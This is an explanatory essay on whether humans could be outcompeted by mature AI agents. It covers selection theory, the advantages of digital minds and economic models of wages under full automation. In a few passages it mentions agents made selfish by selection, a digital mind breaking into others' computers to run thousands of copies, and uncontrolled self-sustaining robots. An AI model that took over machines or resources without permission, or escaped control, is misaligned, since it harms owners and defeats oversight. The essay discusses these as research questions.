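# Can humanity stay competitive with mature AI agents, and what happens if it cannot?

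## The argument, and what it means to call humans suboptimal

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, such as writing and testing a program or planning an advertising campaign. A mature AI agent is a hypothetical system that would act on its own over long periods and do nearly all tasks at least as well as a skilled human, at lower cost. Some researchers and philosophers fear that in a world full of mature agents, employers would have no reason to hire people, and owners and officials who relied on human judgement would fall behind those who did not. They also fear that things people value for their own sake, such as friendship, play and conscious experience, might disappear even if something intelligent survived.

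Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Mature AI agents will do nearly all tasks better and more cheaply than humans.
2. Selection will act strongly on who works, who owns things and who makes decisions.
3. Under strong selection, the less efficient lose ground.
4. Much of what humans value costs efficiency.
5. Nothing will restrain the competition.

The conclusion is that humans, and much of what they value, will be pushed aside.

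Premise 1 establishes very little by itself. A retired teacher on a pension may be worse at most paid work than someone half her age, but she loses nothing by it because her income does not depend on her output. Under Premise 2, she would lose that protection, because income, property and authority depend on performance. Premise 4 extends the conclusion from people to the things they care about. Without it, the argument would leave open the possibility that humans dwindle while their successors still make friends and enjoy music.

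"Pushed aside" and the more usual term, "outcompeted", are both vague. They can mean that a group holds a shrinking share of a growing total, in which case it can still get richer every year, or that it loses what it already has. Being outcompeted is also different from being harmed, since people with a smaller share may live better than they did before. And it doesn't reduce a person's moral worth, even if a machine does their job for a tenth of the price.

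The idea is older than computers. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter from the English writer Samuel Butler. Butler started from the simplest devices, the lever, the wedge and the pulley, and said that machinery had developed far faster than animals or plants ever had. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of mechanisation and evolutionary thought, he then asked where the trend would end. The University of Oxford's *Related to Speculation regarding the future evolution of mind (c.1850-1940)* reproduces his answer, that people were creating their own successors and would in time find themselves "the inferior race". Butler meant inferior in power and in self-control, since the machines would feel no jealousy or avarice, and he treated being overtaken by them as the same thing as being worth less than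 them.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that human DNA will have lost an evolutionary race to a new kind of competitor once robots can carry human culture forward and build their own successors. Humans already store much of that culture outside their genes, in libraries and computers. In another of his predictions, recorded by Elon University, a company goes bankrupt and leaves its robot laboratory running in space with nobody in charge. The robots become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and pose a serious problem for humans on Earth.

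Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, puts the case in openly Darwinian terms. Companies and countries that decline to hand decisions to AI agents will, he expects, lose to those that do. That comes close to asserting premises 1 to 3 outright. He does not accept premise 5. Regulation and better institutions could weaken the pressure, in his view, and coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop it, so his conclusion is a warning and not a prophecy. (His further claim, that selection would make the agents selfish, is a separate one.)

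### Selection without biology

Selection is the process by which some variants in a population become more common because of traits that help them survive or spread. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin supplied the usual test for when it happens. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

- **Variation.** Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
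- **Differential fitness.** Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
- **Heredity.** Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

The list doesn't mention genes. Lewontin points out that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents because of culture. The list doesn't mention scarcity either, so selection can happen without competition for food. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they could ever use, selection occurs as long as one divides faster than the other.

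One of Lewontin's examples shows how a type can lose nearly all its share of a population while still growing. Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA with an enzyme that copies it and watched the RNA evolve in a test tube. When the mixture contained a chemical that interferes with copying, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. If the two started in equal numbers, with the chemical present and plenty of ingredients, then after 41 minutes the ordinary RNA would have doubled ten times, growing about a thousandfold, and the mutant would have doubled more than twenty times. The ordinary RNA would have fallen from half of the mixture to less than a tenth of one per cent, though its amount had grown the whole time. That amount would shrink only if something else happened, such as a shortage of ingredients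 or the arrival of a rival that broke it down to use as material. Similarly, AI agents could get rich faster than people do without people becoming poor.

Philosophers of biology have found problems with the three conditions. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's version perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory and offers two replacements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* notes that Lewontin himself changed the wording in 1978, when he asked only that offspring resemble their parents in their traits, with no mention of inherited fitness. It also describes two counterexamples that matter for AI. In one, two variants leave the same average number of offspring, but the population still evolves because one variant reproduces twice as fast. Software can go through generations much faster than people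 do, so counting "offspring" per generation would miss most of its advantage. In the other, a population meets all three conditions but settles into a stable mixture in which several variants persist indefinitely. Even if humans and AI agents formed one population under selection, neither would necessarily vanish.

The larger a fitter type's advantage, the faster it takes over. Suppose that each generation multiplies the ratio of the new type to the old by 1 + s. To grow from one in ten thousand to half the population, the new type has to raise that ratio about ten-thousandfold, which takes roughly ln(10,000)/s generations, or 9.2/s. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, give matching figures for humans. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, while one that raises it by 10 per cent needs 92 generations, or 2,300 years. If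 a generation lasted a week, the same 10 per cent advantage would take under two years. Hendrycks's argument relies heavily on generations being short, since he thinks that several generations of AI agents could pass within minutes. The calculation assumes that the advantage is constant, that the environment doesn't change, and that each generation of agents passes its traits to the next.

Under strong selection, small differences in efficiency decide which variants spread, and there is little room for waste. But Bostrom and Sandberg cite a review of published studies which found that selection on most traits, in most species, is fairly weak. A defender of premise 2 therefore can't rely on a general appeal to evolution, and has to show that particular markets, armies or governments would select much more strongly than most natural environments do.

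### Optimal at what, and where

Calling humans suboptimal means claiming that some feasible alternative does a stated task more efficiently in a stated environment. The word means nothing unless both the task and the environment are specified. For example, the mutant RNA was twice as good as its rival in one mixture and no better in another.

Competitors can't always be put in a single ranking, either. A shark beats a gorilla in the sea but loses to it on land, so we can't say which is more competitive without specifying the location. Rankings can also be circular, as in rock, paper, scissors, where every move beats one rival and loses to the other.

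A worker's efficiency depends partly on rules and tastes, so someone who is hopeless under one set can be indispensable under another. People create much of this environment. A law that reserves jury service for humans makes a human the only feasible juror, however well a machine weighs evidence. Customers who want to watch people play chess will pay people to play it, although programs have played better for decades. Whether such arrangements could last under pressure is an open question. The argument also depends heavily on the definition of a mature agent, because an agent that is better than a person at nearly everything will usually be better whichever task one picks.

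A second slide, from capability to fitness, is harder to spot. Hendrycks ends his comparison of humans and AIs by concluding that AIs will be more "capable and fit" than humans on every dimension. Capability is skill at tasks, while fitness is how fast a type grows or spreads in a given environment, and one often occurs without the other. Wheat can't do a farmer's work, but it covers enormous areas because farmers sow it. Hendrycks connects the two for products by arguing that people copy and improve the systems that serve them well, so capable systems spread. That seems right for competition between AI systems. It is a much weaker claim about competition between AI systems and people, because a human population does not shrink each time somebody installs a program. A firm that replaces ten clerks with software changes who does the clerical work, but whether the clerks end up poor depends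 on what else they own, what else they can sell and what their government does.

"Less efficient" means costing more per task in premise 1, but growing more slowly or losing ground in premise 3. Only premise 2 connects the two meanings, and only where task performance determines who gets resources.

### Why evolved humans fall short by human standards

People also fall short of what they themselves would choose to be. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied when attempts to improve the human body or mind are likely to work and when they are likely to backfire. They had medicine in mind rather than competition with machines. For any proposed change, they ask why humans have not already evolved that way if it would be an improvement. If nobody can answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback. They find three kinds of good answer, and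 each describes a case where the human design is not the best available.

Sometimes the trade-offs have changed. A craving for sugar and fat made sense when food was scarce and unreliable, but in a rich country, where both are plentiful, it leads to obesity and diabetes. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and the width of the birth canal long restricted how large a newborn's head could be. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have loosened both limits, so a somewhat larger or more active brain might now be a net benefit, even though it would have been a disadvantage to a hunter-gatherer.

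In other cases, what spreads genes differs from what makes a life go well. Contraception is the clearest example, since it prevents reproduction and people are glad to have it. Bostrom and Sandberg also describe the hedonic treadmill, the tendency to get used to any good thing and want more. This restlessness, like jealousy and anxiety, may have helped human ancestors survive and reproduce, but it makes people today less happy than they could be.

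The last group of cases concerns the limits on what natural selection can build. Living cells assemble proteins in water with weak chemical forces, so no animal could have evolved diamond-coated teeth, or silicon chips to speed up its thinking. Selection also gets stuck with poor designs. Humans would probably have done better without an appendix, which was of little use to them and could kill them when it became infected. But a smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a larger one, so every small step towards losing the organ makes matters worse. Selection cannot remove it in one step, whereas an engineer could start from the goal and work backwards.

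The argument bears most directly on AI in the case of silicon. If materials and methods outside the reach of biology allow better thinking per dollar, it would be odd for the human brain to be the best possible thinker. But the same paper also gives reasons to doubt that improvement will be easy. Bostrom and Sandberg stress how often people damage complex evolved systems when they try to alter them, and in 2008 they still rated the human brain far above anything engineers had designed.

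Bostrom and Sandberg's distinction between fitness and well-being partly supports premise 4. They imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate and ask why humans are not that compassionate already. Their guess is that a kinder person would have been worse at threatening revenge, would have spared enemies who came back later, and would have helped others beyond any hope of return. The same effects that make compassion attractive would have reduced fitness. Contraception also reduces fitness, and they remark that, in the long run, selection could produce people who directly want as many children as possible. Yet they also see considerable overlap between fitness and what people value, since health, good eyesight and musical talent probably helped our ancestors too. The claim that "much of what humans value costs efficiency" therefore looks true of some values and false of others, and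 is too strong as a blanket statement.

### Humans and digital minds compared

Hendrycks's comparison of human and AI fitness and Sotala's older *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) together list most of the advantages of digital minds. Sotala covers both artificial minds and uploads, which are hypothetical software copies of particular human brains. Both writers describe what digital minds could do in principle, without reporting measurements of a working agent.

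Copying is the advantage that depends on the fewest assumptions. A human child takes nine months to gestate and then, by Sotala's estimate, two or three decades to become productive, at a cost in the United States of between 216,000 and 252,000 dollars over the first 18 years. The child shares half of each parent's genes and none of their training. A finished digital worker can duplicate itself, skills included, in the time it takes to copy a file, and the only further cost is a computer to run the copy on. Sotala estimates that a digital mind willing to break into other people's machines, and no better at it than the best malware authors of 2012, could run about 12,000 copies of itself. He assumes home computers a hundred times faster than those of the time and a mind that needs only ten trillion operations a second, so the figure is only an illustration. The comparison also favors the machine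 because it starts after the first copy exists. Developing that copy may take years and a great deal of money, and a fair comparison would spread the expense over all the copies.

Hendrycks's claim about speed is more dramatic and less secure. Microprocessors operate between a million and a billion times faster than neurons. Taking the lower number, he estimates that, all else being equal, an AI could do the equivalent of 11 days' thinking for every second that passes for a human. But all else is not equal, because a thought takes more than one clock cycle, and a computer may need an enormous number of operations to do what a brain does with billions of slow neurons working at once. Adding processors helps only up to a point. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, by which a program that can divide a fraction f of its work among n processors speeds up by a factor of 1/((1−f) + f/n). If 95 per cent of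 the work can be divided, a thousand processors make the program about twenty times faster, and a million more would barely improve on that. Extra hardware may instead let a mind consider more at once, which Sotala likens to a bigger working memory. Even modest differences in speed would matter, since by his arithmetic a mind that runs 10 per cent faster than its rival gains more than a month every year.

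Hendrycks imagines a system that reads every book on a subject within hours and forgets almost none of it. Digital minds may differ most from humans in their ability to share skills. When a surgeon learns an operation, her colleagues still have to learn it for themselves. Sotala suggests that if skills come in separable modules, one digital mind could master a skill and share it with all the others.

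A person cannot rearrange her brain or enlarge her skull, but a digital mind might rewrite its own methods, remove boredom and fatigue, or make thousands of altered copies, test them and delete the failures. Better methods can matter more than better machines. Sotala cites a finding that performance on one production-planning problem improved 43-million-fold between 1988 and 2003, with faster hardware contributing a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. He cautions that most of these advantages depend on minds being easy to understand and modify, and that intelligence may turn out to be a collection of special-purpose tricks with no compact theory behind it. A mind that edits its own motives could also ruin them, for instance by making itself believe that it had reached its goals. Hendrycks describes modern AI systems as opaque even to the people who build them, which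 is a safety concern and also a reason to doubt that such systems could redesign themselves at will. Training new copies and keeping the good ones requires less understanding, so this opacity reduces the advantage but doesn't eliminate it.

The two lists differ on coordination. People can maintain only 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, according to figures that Hendrycks cites, while AI systems might manage thousands or millions. Large human groups also suffer from free riding, because each member gains by letting the others do the work. Sotala thinks that identical copies with a single goal and no interest in their own survival could cooperate perfectly, whereas Hendrycks expects selection to produce selfish agents. Both could be right about different systems, but the same agents cannot both cooperate perfectly and be ruthlessly selfish towards one another. Sotala adds that uploads might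 cooperate no better than the people they came from. He also reports the writer James Bach's objection that companies, churches and governments are already agents more powerful than any individual, and that AI would only add to their power. The parallel is useful, but existing organisations consist of people and have to keep at least some of them fed, which an organisation of software would not.

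The human body compares best with machines on energy use. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on a little under 100 watts, of which the brain uses about 20. How much energy a digital mind would need is unknown. Estimates of the required computation in Sotala's survey range from about 10¹¹ operations a second for an efficiently designed AI to 10²⁵ for a detailed copy of a brain. For competition, the relevant measure is energy per finished task, not the brain's power use alone. The human total includes upbringing, housing, heating and transport, as well as the energy used during sleep, and the AI total includes development.

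### Where humans do better

Any list of human strengths can go out of date. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec observed that the best robots cost as much as a house and had computers just powerful enough to simulate an insect's nervous system. Six years later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he wrote that computers were far superior to humans at calculation but still no match for them at recognition and navigation. This puzzled people, because recognising a face feels easy and long division does not. Moravec's explanation was that the human brain is not a general-purpose computer but evolved to be strongest at the things that kept our ancestors alive. His contrast fits the rule that optimality is relative to a task. It also shows that a list of present strengths can be a poor forecast, since "computers cannot recognise things" was a reasonable remark in 1999 but would not be now.

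In 2023 Hendrycks acknowledged that humans still did better than AIs at many tasks, but he expected the number of such tasks to keep shrinking. He used games to show how suddenly AIs can overtake humans. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play only chess. AlphaZero, a later system that learned by playing against itself, began beating ordinary chess players after about two hours and went on to master Go as well. Hendrycks infers that once AI systems catch up with humans at a task, they tend to pull far ahead almost at once.

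Games are a favourable case for that inference because they have fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of rounds without touching the outside world. In raising a child or settling a dispute between neighbours, feedback comes late, people disagree about what counts as success, and nobody can run the case a million times. Sotala mentions a related human advantage, which is that people come equipped with an efficient model of how people behave, while an artificial mind may begin without one. He expects that lead to erode as digital minds learn, and it is hard to see why it would be permanent. These considerations are relevant to how long particular human strengths will last, but they do not show that any task will always be beyond machines.

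Premise 1 requires systems that are broad, able to work independently for long stretches, and cheaper than a skilled person. Beating humans at one task, as Deep Blue did at chess, is not enough. A broad system could also fall short because it is unreliable. If an agent completes nine jobs in ten and a person has to find and repair the tenth, the agent's price should include that person's wages and the damage from any failure she misses. A test score leaves out both costs. An employer who ignored them could easily conclude that humans had become suboptimal at a job while still depending on them to get it done.

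## Whether human work would still be worth paying for

Suppose agents become reliable and can do every job better and more cheaply than a person. Comparative advantage is a sound principle for deciding which work people should do, but it doesn't determine how much that work pays. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good when they give up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would. Someone can have one even against a rival who is better at everything, and this is the basis of a common argument that people would still find work.

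### Comparative advantage and the ceiling on wages

Suppose an economy has two goods, A and B. An agent can make 100 units of A or 50 of B in an hour, and a person can make one unit of either. The agent gives up two units of A for every unit of B it makes, while the person gives up only one, so she should make B. Her hour of work then saves an agent a fiftieth of an hour on B, which is enough time to make two extra units of A. If she had made A herself, there would have been only one extra unit, so specialising doubles the value of her hour.

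But nobody will pay her more for a unit of B than an agent would charge. If an agent-hour costs $10, the fiftieth of an hour an agent needs to match her hour's work costs $0.20, so that is the most she can earn per hour. Making A would earn her $0.10, so following her comparative advantage doubles her pay but still leaves it very low.

The same reasoning limits wages wherever agents are full substitutes, meaning that buyers get the same thing and don't care who made it. If q is the amount of computing needed to do one human hour of work, and p is the price of a unit of computing, the hourly wage cannot exceed p × q, because an employer who paid more could save money by renting computers. For physical work, p must also include the cost of robots and the energy they use. The limit applies even if no agent takes the job, because the option of hiring one is enough to hold the wage down.

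In some jobs the limit is still higher than what people earn. Monperrus (2026) gives the example of someone who skims a 40-page report and finds the main point in ten minutes, while an agent reads every line and costs more. He also mentions Microsoft data on workflows in which agents cost more than the equivalent human labour, but gives no figures. The limit can fall quickly, though. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, based on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. If the cost of a whole job fell that fast, a limit of $10 an hour would drop to 77 cents after one year and 6 cents after two. The real decline is probably slower, because jobs are messier than tests.

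Whether a wage of twenty cents an hour means starvation depends on prices. In the example, a unit of A costs ten cents, so an hour's wage buys two units of A or one of B. Without agents to trade with, the same person would have had only one unit of either for an hour's work. She is therefore slightly better off than before the agents arrived, even though she earns a tiny fraction of what an agent produces.

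Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) extends that observation to whole economies. It assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing will grow without limit. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with food, energy and defence. He calls other work supplementary, and suggests this may include crafts and hospitality. In the long run, computers do all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, and a worker's wage settles at the value of the computing needed to replace her. Supplementary work may still be done entirely by people, but it pays less than the value of the computing needed to replace them, because otherwise somebody would automate it.

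People and machines would not simply divide the essential work between them, as two trading countries might. If agents made some essential goods and people made the rest, the agents' output would keep growing while the people's stood still, until shortages of the human-made goods held everything back. Agents would have to start making those too. If all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

Y = v(Q + H)

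where Q is the economy's computing, H is human labour converted into the computing that would replace it, and v is what a unit of computing produces. The two contributions add together. Before full automation they multiplied each other, so that more computers made each worker more productive, and that link is now gone. Labour's share of income, H/(Q + H), heads towards zero as Q grows. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and cites an estimate of 10⁵⁴ for the computing an economy might have in the distant future. Ten billion brains at the higher figure come to 10²⁸, so people would earn about one part in 10²⁶ of total income from their work.

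But Restrepo concludes that total wages would be no lower than before AI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would earn what people earned before AI. If that were more than they earned outside the zone, a competitive economy would already have them working the old way, so their wages outside must be at least as high. Humans would therefore be outcompeted in the sense that their share of income would shrink toward zero, even though their total wages would not fall. Individual wages could still fall, and a surgeon whose skill had been scarce could lose a great deal while cleaners gained.

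### Land, energy and the cost of living

The zone without AI needs fields, water and electricity, and the owners of data centres may bid for them too. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if the economy depends on other finite resources. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the total of wages and rents would still rise, though workers who own no land could still lose out.

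Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes those resources the centre of the argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is his term for technology that can replace human workers in all tasks.) He starts from a standard formula for output:

Y = T × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Here T is technology, L labour, K capital such as factories and roads, and W land. Agents that can do any human job count as additional labour. If labour grows while technology, capital and land stay the same, each extra worker adds less than the last and wages fall. Barnett thinks this could happen quickly, because the world's computing doubles every few years and nobody could double the American railway network in that time. Investment might eventually provide enough factories and railways, but it cannot create more land.

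How far wages fall depends on land's share of income. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land and technology stay the same, wages in Barnett's formula are multiplied by 1,000 to the power −c, where c is that share. If land's share is a tenth, wages fall by half, and doubling general productivity would cancel the loss. If it is three-tenths, they fall by about seven-eighths. The formula assumes that people can always replace some land with labour and machines. Where they cannot, wages would fall further.

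Barnett expects that, for a while, better technology will raise wages more than growth in the number of agents lowers them. He doubts that this can last forever, because even 1 per cent annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, further growth in the number of agents pushes wages down.

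In an economy of humans alone, wages can't stay below the cost of survival for long, because workers die and the survivors become scarce. If agents can replace those workers, wages can fall as low as the cost of running an agent. The cost of living can also rise. An owner who can earn more by renting a field for a data centre and its power supply will rent it to a farmer only if wheat becomes expensive enough for the farmer to match that rent. The woman in the example earns $1.60 for an eight-hour day. She can afford to eat if agents make food as cheaply as they make A and B, but not if rising rents push the price of a day's food to $3, even though she has a job and a comparative advantage.

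Barnett puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal guesses, and his argument supports the long-run direction much better than it supports either number. He distinguishes wages from welfare, since people could live on investments, government payments or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further and expect wages to collapse while living standards rise sharply.

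### The path wages might take

Wages could rise for a long time before they fall. The economist Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* gives an early model of this, in which ordinary computers make workers more productive and machine intelligences replace them. At first, machine intelligences cost too much to be worth building, and wages rise in step with output per person. Once the machines are cheap enough, investors build them until an extra hour of human work is worth no more than an extra hour of machine work. Wages then fall as fast as computer prices, which halve every two years in Hanson's example.

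The collapse would come during a boom. With what Hanson considers conservative numbers, world output grows by 4.3 per cent a year before machine intelligence and by 45 per cent a year after it, so the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. In a version where computers take over jobs gradually, they could go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years. This assumes that output per person grows by 22 per cent a year and that the human advantage is three times as large in the harder jobs as in the easier ones. Hanson also assumes that investors can build machines instantly and that no new kinds of jobs appear. He assumes diminishing returns to all inputs together, which has much the same effect as Barnett's fixed supply of land. In Hanson's example, doubling every input raises output by only about 70 per cent.

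Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a race between automation and investment. They split work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. As technology improves, machines can do tasks further and further up the ranking. Displaced workers crowd into the tasks that remain, which pushes wages down. But automation also raises output and encourages investment, and more machinery makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages keep rising as long as capital builds up fast enough to keep labour scarce. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

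| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, without ever finishing | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
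| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but a long tail of hard tasks remains | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

Under the model's parameter values, the "collapse" in wages is a fall from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds. Once machines can do everything, no amount of saving prevents this fall, because labour then earns the same return as the capital that can replace it.

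The outlook for wages is worse if production also depends on a scarce resource. When Korinek and Suh assume that a tenth of output goes to the owners of minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Automating research has the opposite effect, because faster discovery raises the productivity of everything, including human work, and can increase wages even after full automation. Korinek and Suh expect both effects but do not model them together, so their results don't show which would be stronger.

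Not every recent model predicts that wages will fall. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI lowers wages only if it can replace labour more easily than existing estimates suggest, although labour's share of income shrinks even when AI replaces labour much less easily than that. Those estimates describe the technologies people have used so far. They are a reasonable guide to the next few years but a poor one to the world that premise 1 describes, because a mature agent can, by definition, replace a worker far more easily.

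### The comparison with horses

Horses are the standard example of workers that technology made redundant. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something throughout, but they were still outcompeted in the stronger sense of losing what they already had.

The essay *What about the horses* argues that people would fare better against AI than horses did against engines. It gives three reasons. First, engines beat horses by about the same margin at everything horses did, whereas an AI might be worth a thousand software engineers but only two economists. Second, people, unlike horses, can use the new technology themselves. Third, people spent the money engines saved on things horses couldn't provide, but those who grow rich from AI may spend their money on things other people make.

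The unequal margins give people little protection. In the worked example, the agent was a hundred times better than the person at making A and fifty times better at making B, and she still earned only twenty cents. One reader replied to the essay that buyers care about who does the job most cheaply, whatever the ratios are. Another pointed out that AI workers are easy to copy. If people keep an edge in some part of the economy, it has to be large enough to make up for that, or agents will take over that work too. The point about tractors is stronger, and it explains why farmers did well out of machines, but it no longer applies once the tractor can drive itself.

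The history of horses also shows that a technology can take decades to replace what it first makes more useful. Horse numbers kept growing for decades after the railways arrived, because horses still had to carry goods from the station to the shop. Somebody who studied the horse market in 1900 would have concluded that engines and horses complemented each other.

The comparison with horses is a much weaker guide to human survival. Horse numbers fell because owners stopped breeding them, but employers don't decide how many people there are, and people can own property and vote. More encouragingly, the horse population partly recovered once people began to keep horses mainly for riding and sport, though the owners pay for that with money they earned elsewhere.

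### What could keep wages up

Optimists have a good case while computing is scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once if they used the best models. The world has more than three billion workers. Even if each agent did the work of several people, there would be too few agents to do everyone's work, and their owners would use them where they earned the most. Scarcity also raises p, the price of computing, and with it the ceiling on wages. But the estimate rises to billions of agents if they use efficient open models, which anyone can download and run. Whether computing is scarce therefore depends on how much work needs the best models.

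Restrepo shows that the type of scarcity also affects how workers experience automation. If computing is scarce, automation spreads gradually, total wages rise throughout, and workers have time to move. If computing is plentiful but know-how is scarce, firms can automate a task as soon as someone discovers how. People who can still do something machines can't may earn large premiums, then lose them suddenly when the last of their tasks is automated. Neither kind of scarcity looks permanent. Korinek and Suh point out that people can build more chips and chip factories, so high returns on computing attract investment until the high returns disappear.

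A more durable hope is that some tasks will never be automated. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise forever if the supply of ever harder tasks is large enough and no fixed resource holds wages back. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), as the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, labour income depends on how fast that share shrinks compared with how fast technology raises the value of the remaining human work, so even a tiny share could still pay well. But premise 1 allows for very few tasks that can't be automated, and Korinek and Suh themselves treat a limit on task difficulty as a serious possibility, because the human brain's computing power is finite.

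People could also remain useful without being necessary. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* describes economies that could run entirely on machines but still produce more with people in them. One example is Y = K + √(KL), where K is capital, including AI, and L is labour. Output is positive even if nobody works. With 100 units of capital per worker, the wage is 5 and labour gets about 4.5 per cent of income. With 10,000 units, the wage is 50 and labour gets about 0.5 per cent. So pay can be high and rising even as labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. This requires a lasting difference between human and machine work. If agents are full substitutes, the ceiling applies again.

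Earlier waves of automation created new jobs to replace the old ones, and many people take comfort from that history. In a talk, *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek answers that no economic law requires this pattern, which held when human labour was the bottleneck. New jobs are also made of tasks, so an agent that can do nearly every task can do most new jobs as soon as they are created.

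The optimists' best argument is that people want some work to be done by other people. Someone who is dying may want a priest who is mortal too. Tennis fans want to watch players who get tired and nervous, and a collector may value a painting because of who made it. These buyers do not regard an agent as a substitute, however good it is, so the price of computing does not limit what they will pay. As they get richer, human wages can rise with their spending. In Hanson's model, if such services keep human labour's share at 5 per cent of output, wages keep rising after machine intelligence arrives, and the economy still doubles every 27 months.

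Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and include judges and lawmakers among them. They doubt that all of them would last. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it would be hard to defend letting humans decide who goes to prison, and a good enough robot might pass for a human priest. Restrepo makes a similar point about care. Few parents would keep a sick child from the best available treatment because the doctor was a machine. These objections are strongest where people want a result, such as a cure or a fair verdict, and much weaker in sport, where people want to watch other people compete. But a handful of athletes and musicians can entertain millions, so their fields may not employ many people. Care could employ far more, since one carer can look after only a few people properly.

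Governments could reserve much more work for humans than customers would choose to. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. Wages rise exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all of the output it could have had.

People who prefer human work also need money to pay for it. Retired people who own shares in data centres can pay carers, who can pay musicians, who can pay for haircuts. If nobody in the group has income from outside, they can still sing for each other and cut each other's hair, but they have to buy food and electricity from sellers who don't want their services. Human services spread income well among people, but they bring in new income only if someone outside the group, whether an AI agent or its owner, also wants them. Wages from this work therefore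 depend on people keeping property or political power, and cannot replace either.

### Jobs in 2026

By 2026 economists had several years of employment data from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, researchers usually score each occupation by its exposure to AI (how many of its tasks AI can do, or how much its workers use AI) and compare the scores with employment records.

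*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most prominent study of this kind, uses data from ADP, which processes payrolls for millions of American workers. It followed employment up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment among people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

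The 19 per cent figure measures the gap between more and less exposed occupations. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), young people's employment fell by 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by 10 per cent in the less exposed. About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and some of the missing workers may have taken different jobs. The decline appears only where firms use AI to automate work. Where they use it to assist workers, employment has been flat or rising, and experienced workers have gained most.

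The cause is in dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google attributed the original finding to interest rates. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a study by Lambert and Schindler, who examined job postings and new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They concluded that remote work explained the fall in entry-level employment better than AI did, perhaps because junior staff are harder to train remotely. But jobs that people can do remotely also tend to be jobs that AI can do. The correlation between the two in their data is 0.7, so it is difficult to attribute the fall to either one.

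Studies from other places do not settle the question. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) lists research that finds declines among young workers in Sweden as well as the United States, and a relative fall in online job postings for occupations exposed to AI across 110 economies. It also lists research that finds no distinct drop in junior hiring after chatbots arrived. None of these studies randomly assigned AI to some occupations and not others, so anything else that affected office jobs after 2022 could produce a similar pattern.

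Evidence on adoption is thinner. *The Capability Transfer* cites a survey in which 35 per cent of entry-level postings required AI skills in 2026, and an earlier count in which 45 per cent of data and analytics postings mentioned AI. These figures show that employers want people who can work with AI, but they provide little evidence of how often an agent does a whole job alone, which is what matters for the wage ceiling.

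Even perfect data from 2026 could not show whether human work will be worth paying for once agents mature. In both Hanson's model and Korinek and Suh's baseline, wages rise before they collapse, so stable employment among experienced workers fits the pessimistic forecasts as well as the optimistic ones. A fall in junior hiring is just as ambiguous, because earlier technologies eliminated particular jobs without lowering wages in general. Wages would be more informative than headcounts, particularly in occupations where an agent can already do the entire job without help. If the pessimists are right, wages in those occupations should start to fall with the price of computing.

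## Whether natural selection would shape AI agents

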